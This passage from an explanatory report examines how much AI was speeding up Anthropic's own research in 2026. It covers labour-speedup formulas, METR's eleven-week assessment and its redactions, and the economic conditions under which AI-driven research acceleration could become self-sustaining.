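| Kwa | about 3.5 | Algorithmic progress only |
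| Greenblatt | about 5.3 | Overall progress |
| AI Futures model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 | Overall progress |
| Anthropic, if the survey measured serial speedup | about 40 | Overall progress |

Kwa and Greenblatt use the same exponent. Kwa's figure is lower because he leaves out training compute, which labour doesn't speed up. If algorithms provide two thirds of overall progress, doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour speedup of 5.3.

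Anthropic's figure needs a different explanation. With Greenblatt's two-thirds share, a speedup of 40 would double the pace of overall progress only if the labour exponent were about 0.25, which is below the range he finds plausible. At his central exponent, progress would be more than five times as fast. He therefore suspects that Anthropic either has its own, less alarming model of AI progress or didn't mean serial labour speedup. If it has such a model, he wants the company to publish it or let a third party review it.

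The claim is easier to defend if the true labour speedup was far below 4. Ten times Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 is 15.5, which doubles overall progress at an exponent of about 0.33. In that case, Anthropic would have been roughly right about how much further the speedup had to rise, but wrong to express it as a multiple of the survey result. Its staff would have to report an uplift of 40 only if their answers stayed inflated by the same factor.

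Anthropic also argued in the card that if AI had helped to make Mythos unusually good, the credit would belong to the earlier models that helped, so this would not count against Mythos. Greenblatt calls this backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

Within months, Anthropic's own estimates came close to the threshold. In April, it described its acceleration as well short of a doubling. By August, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it was telling the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated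 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites speedups from later system cards, at least 1.5 in the one for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. The same post says Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, about what his formula gives for a labour speedup of 1.55.

METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, compute data and researchers. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval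 of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR included newer, unreleased models.

The interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. It may have fallen because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

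A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is the original pace of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, which by Greenblatt's formula would speed up overall progress by only 23%.

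Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the redactions were necessary to avoid showing rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

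It is also unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought it had. Counting only AI's share, the central estimate of 1.7 is below the threshold of two. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3, and with the same 80% share, AI's part would range from 1.24 to 2.6. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands.

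### What the measurement implies about labour

METR's result allows the conversion to run backwards, from overall progress to labour speed. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, Greenblatt's central exponent implies a serial labour speedup of about 3.7. An exponent of 0.7 implies 2.8, and one of 0.3 implies about 11. The last figure is close to the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

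The same measurement also fits a severe compute bottleneck. At an elasticity of 0.5, staff would have to be about 15 times as fast, and progress could never exceed 1.8 times the old pace. Anthropic would then already have nearly all the acceleration that labour can provide. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, with a labour speedup of 3.7, another tenfold increase in labour would make progress about 5.2 times as fast as without AI, though this is outside the range where Greenblatt trusts his formula. An accurate measure of labour speedup would therefore help to show how much more acceleration faster labour could bring.

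Even then, the comparison would be rough because research takes time to reach a finished model. A model that METR scored in October includes ideas from earlier months, when staff had weaker AI. The labour speedup in October may therefore be higher than the speedup that produced the measured progress.

METR saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next year. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion.

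### When faster research feeds itself

A progress multiplier of 2 could stay at 2, or it could keep rising as better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues work out when it would keep rising. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster even without an increase in human staff, training compute or any other outside input.

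Their condition adds up two ways that better algorithms affect the search for new ones. The first is direct. Existing methods can help researchers find new ones, but the easiest improvements are already gone. In most industries, a 1% rise in the level of technology increases the amount of new improvement by well under 1%, so growth slows unless research effort keeps increasing. The second is through AI, because better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more research. Progress accelerates if, together, the two effects of a 1% gain in algorithms raise new improvement by more than 1%.

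Suppose the direct effect of a 1% gain in algorithms is 0.6%. The gain also makes models 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises research output by 0.6%. This indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3%, so the total is 0.9% and growth gradually slows. If each 1% of capability raised research output by 1% instead, the total would be 1.1%, and progress would speed up on its own. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest change in one link can determine whether progress slows or speeds up.

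Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the ECI raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% multiply it by 4. By these estimates, AI speeds up research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

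The 9% could easily be wrong in either direction. It relies on the uplift that engineers report, which they may overestimate. But Cunningham and colleagues, in work published before METR's assessment of Anthropic, find that the return has been increasing. Lifland and colleagues likewise infer that recent ECI points have added more to research productivity than earlier ones. Two of the paper's co-authors, in a note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

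Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop after it starts. If AI lacked research taste, people would still limit progress, and more capable AI would add little if experiments were waiting for chips or training runs were waiting for data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

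Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and loss. This effect resembles the crowding that lowers the parallelisation exponent for human staff, but nobody has measured how strong it is for AI agents.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration that stays narrow, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising research benchmarks but not at most valuable work. Some evidence for this comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which examines the length of the real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length it could manage with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Naam has almost no comparable data from Anthropic,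 so this doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which concerned a different company and well-specified tasks. But the feedback loop depends on AI's usefulness in research, and Naam's findings make it risky to assume that this usefulness is growing 1.9 times as fast just because scores are.
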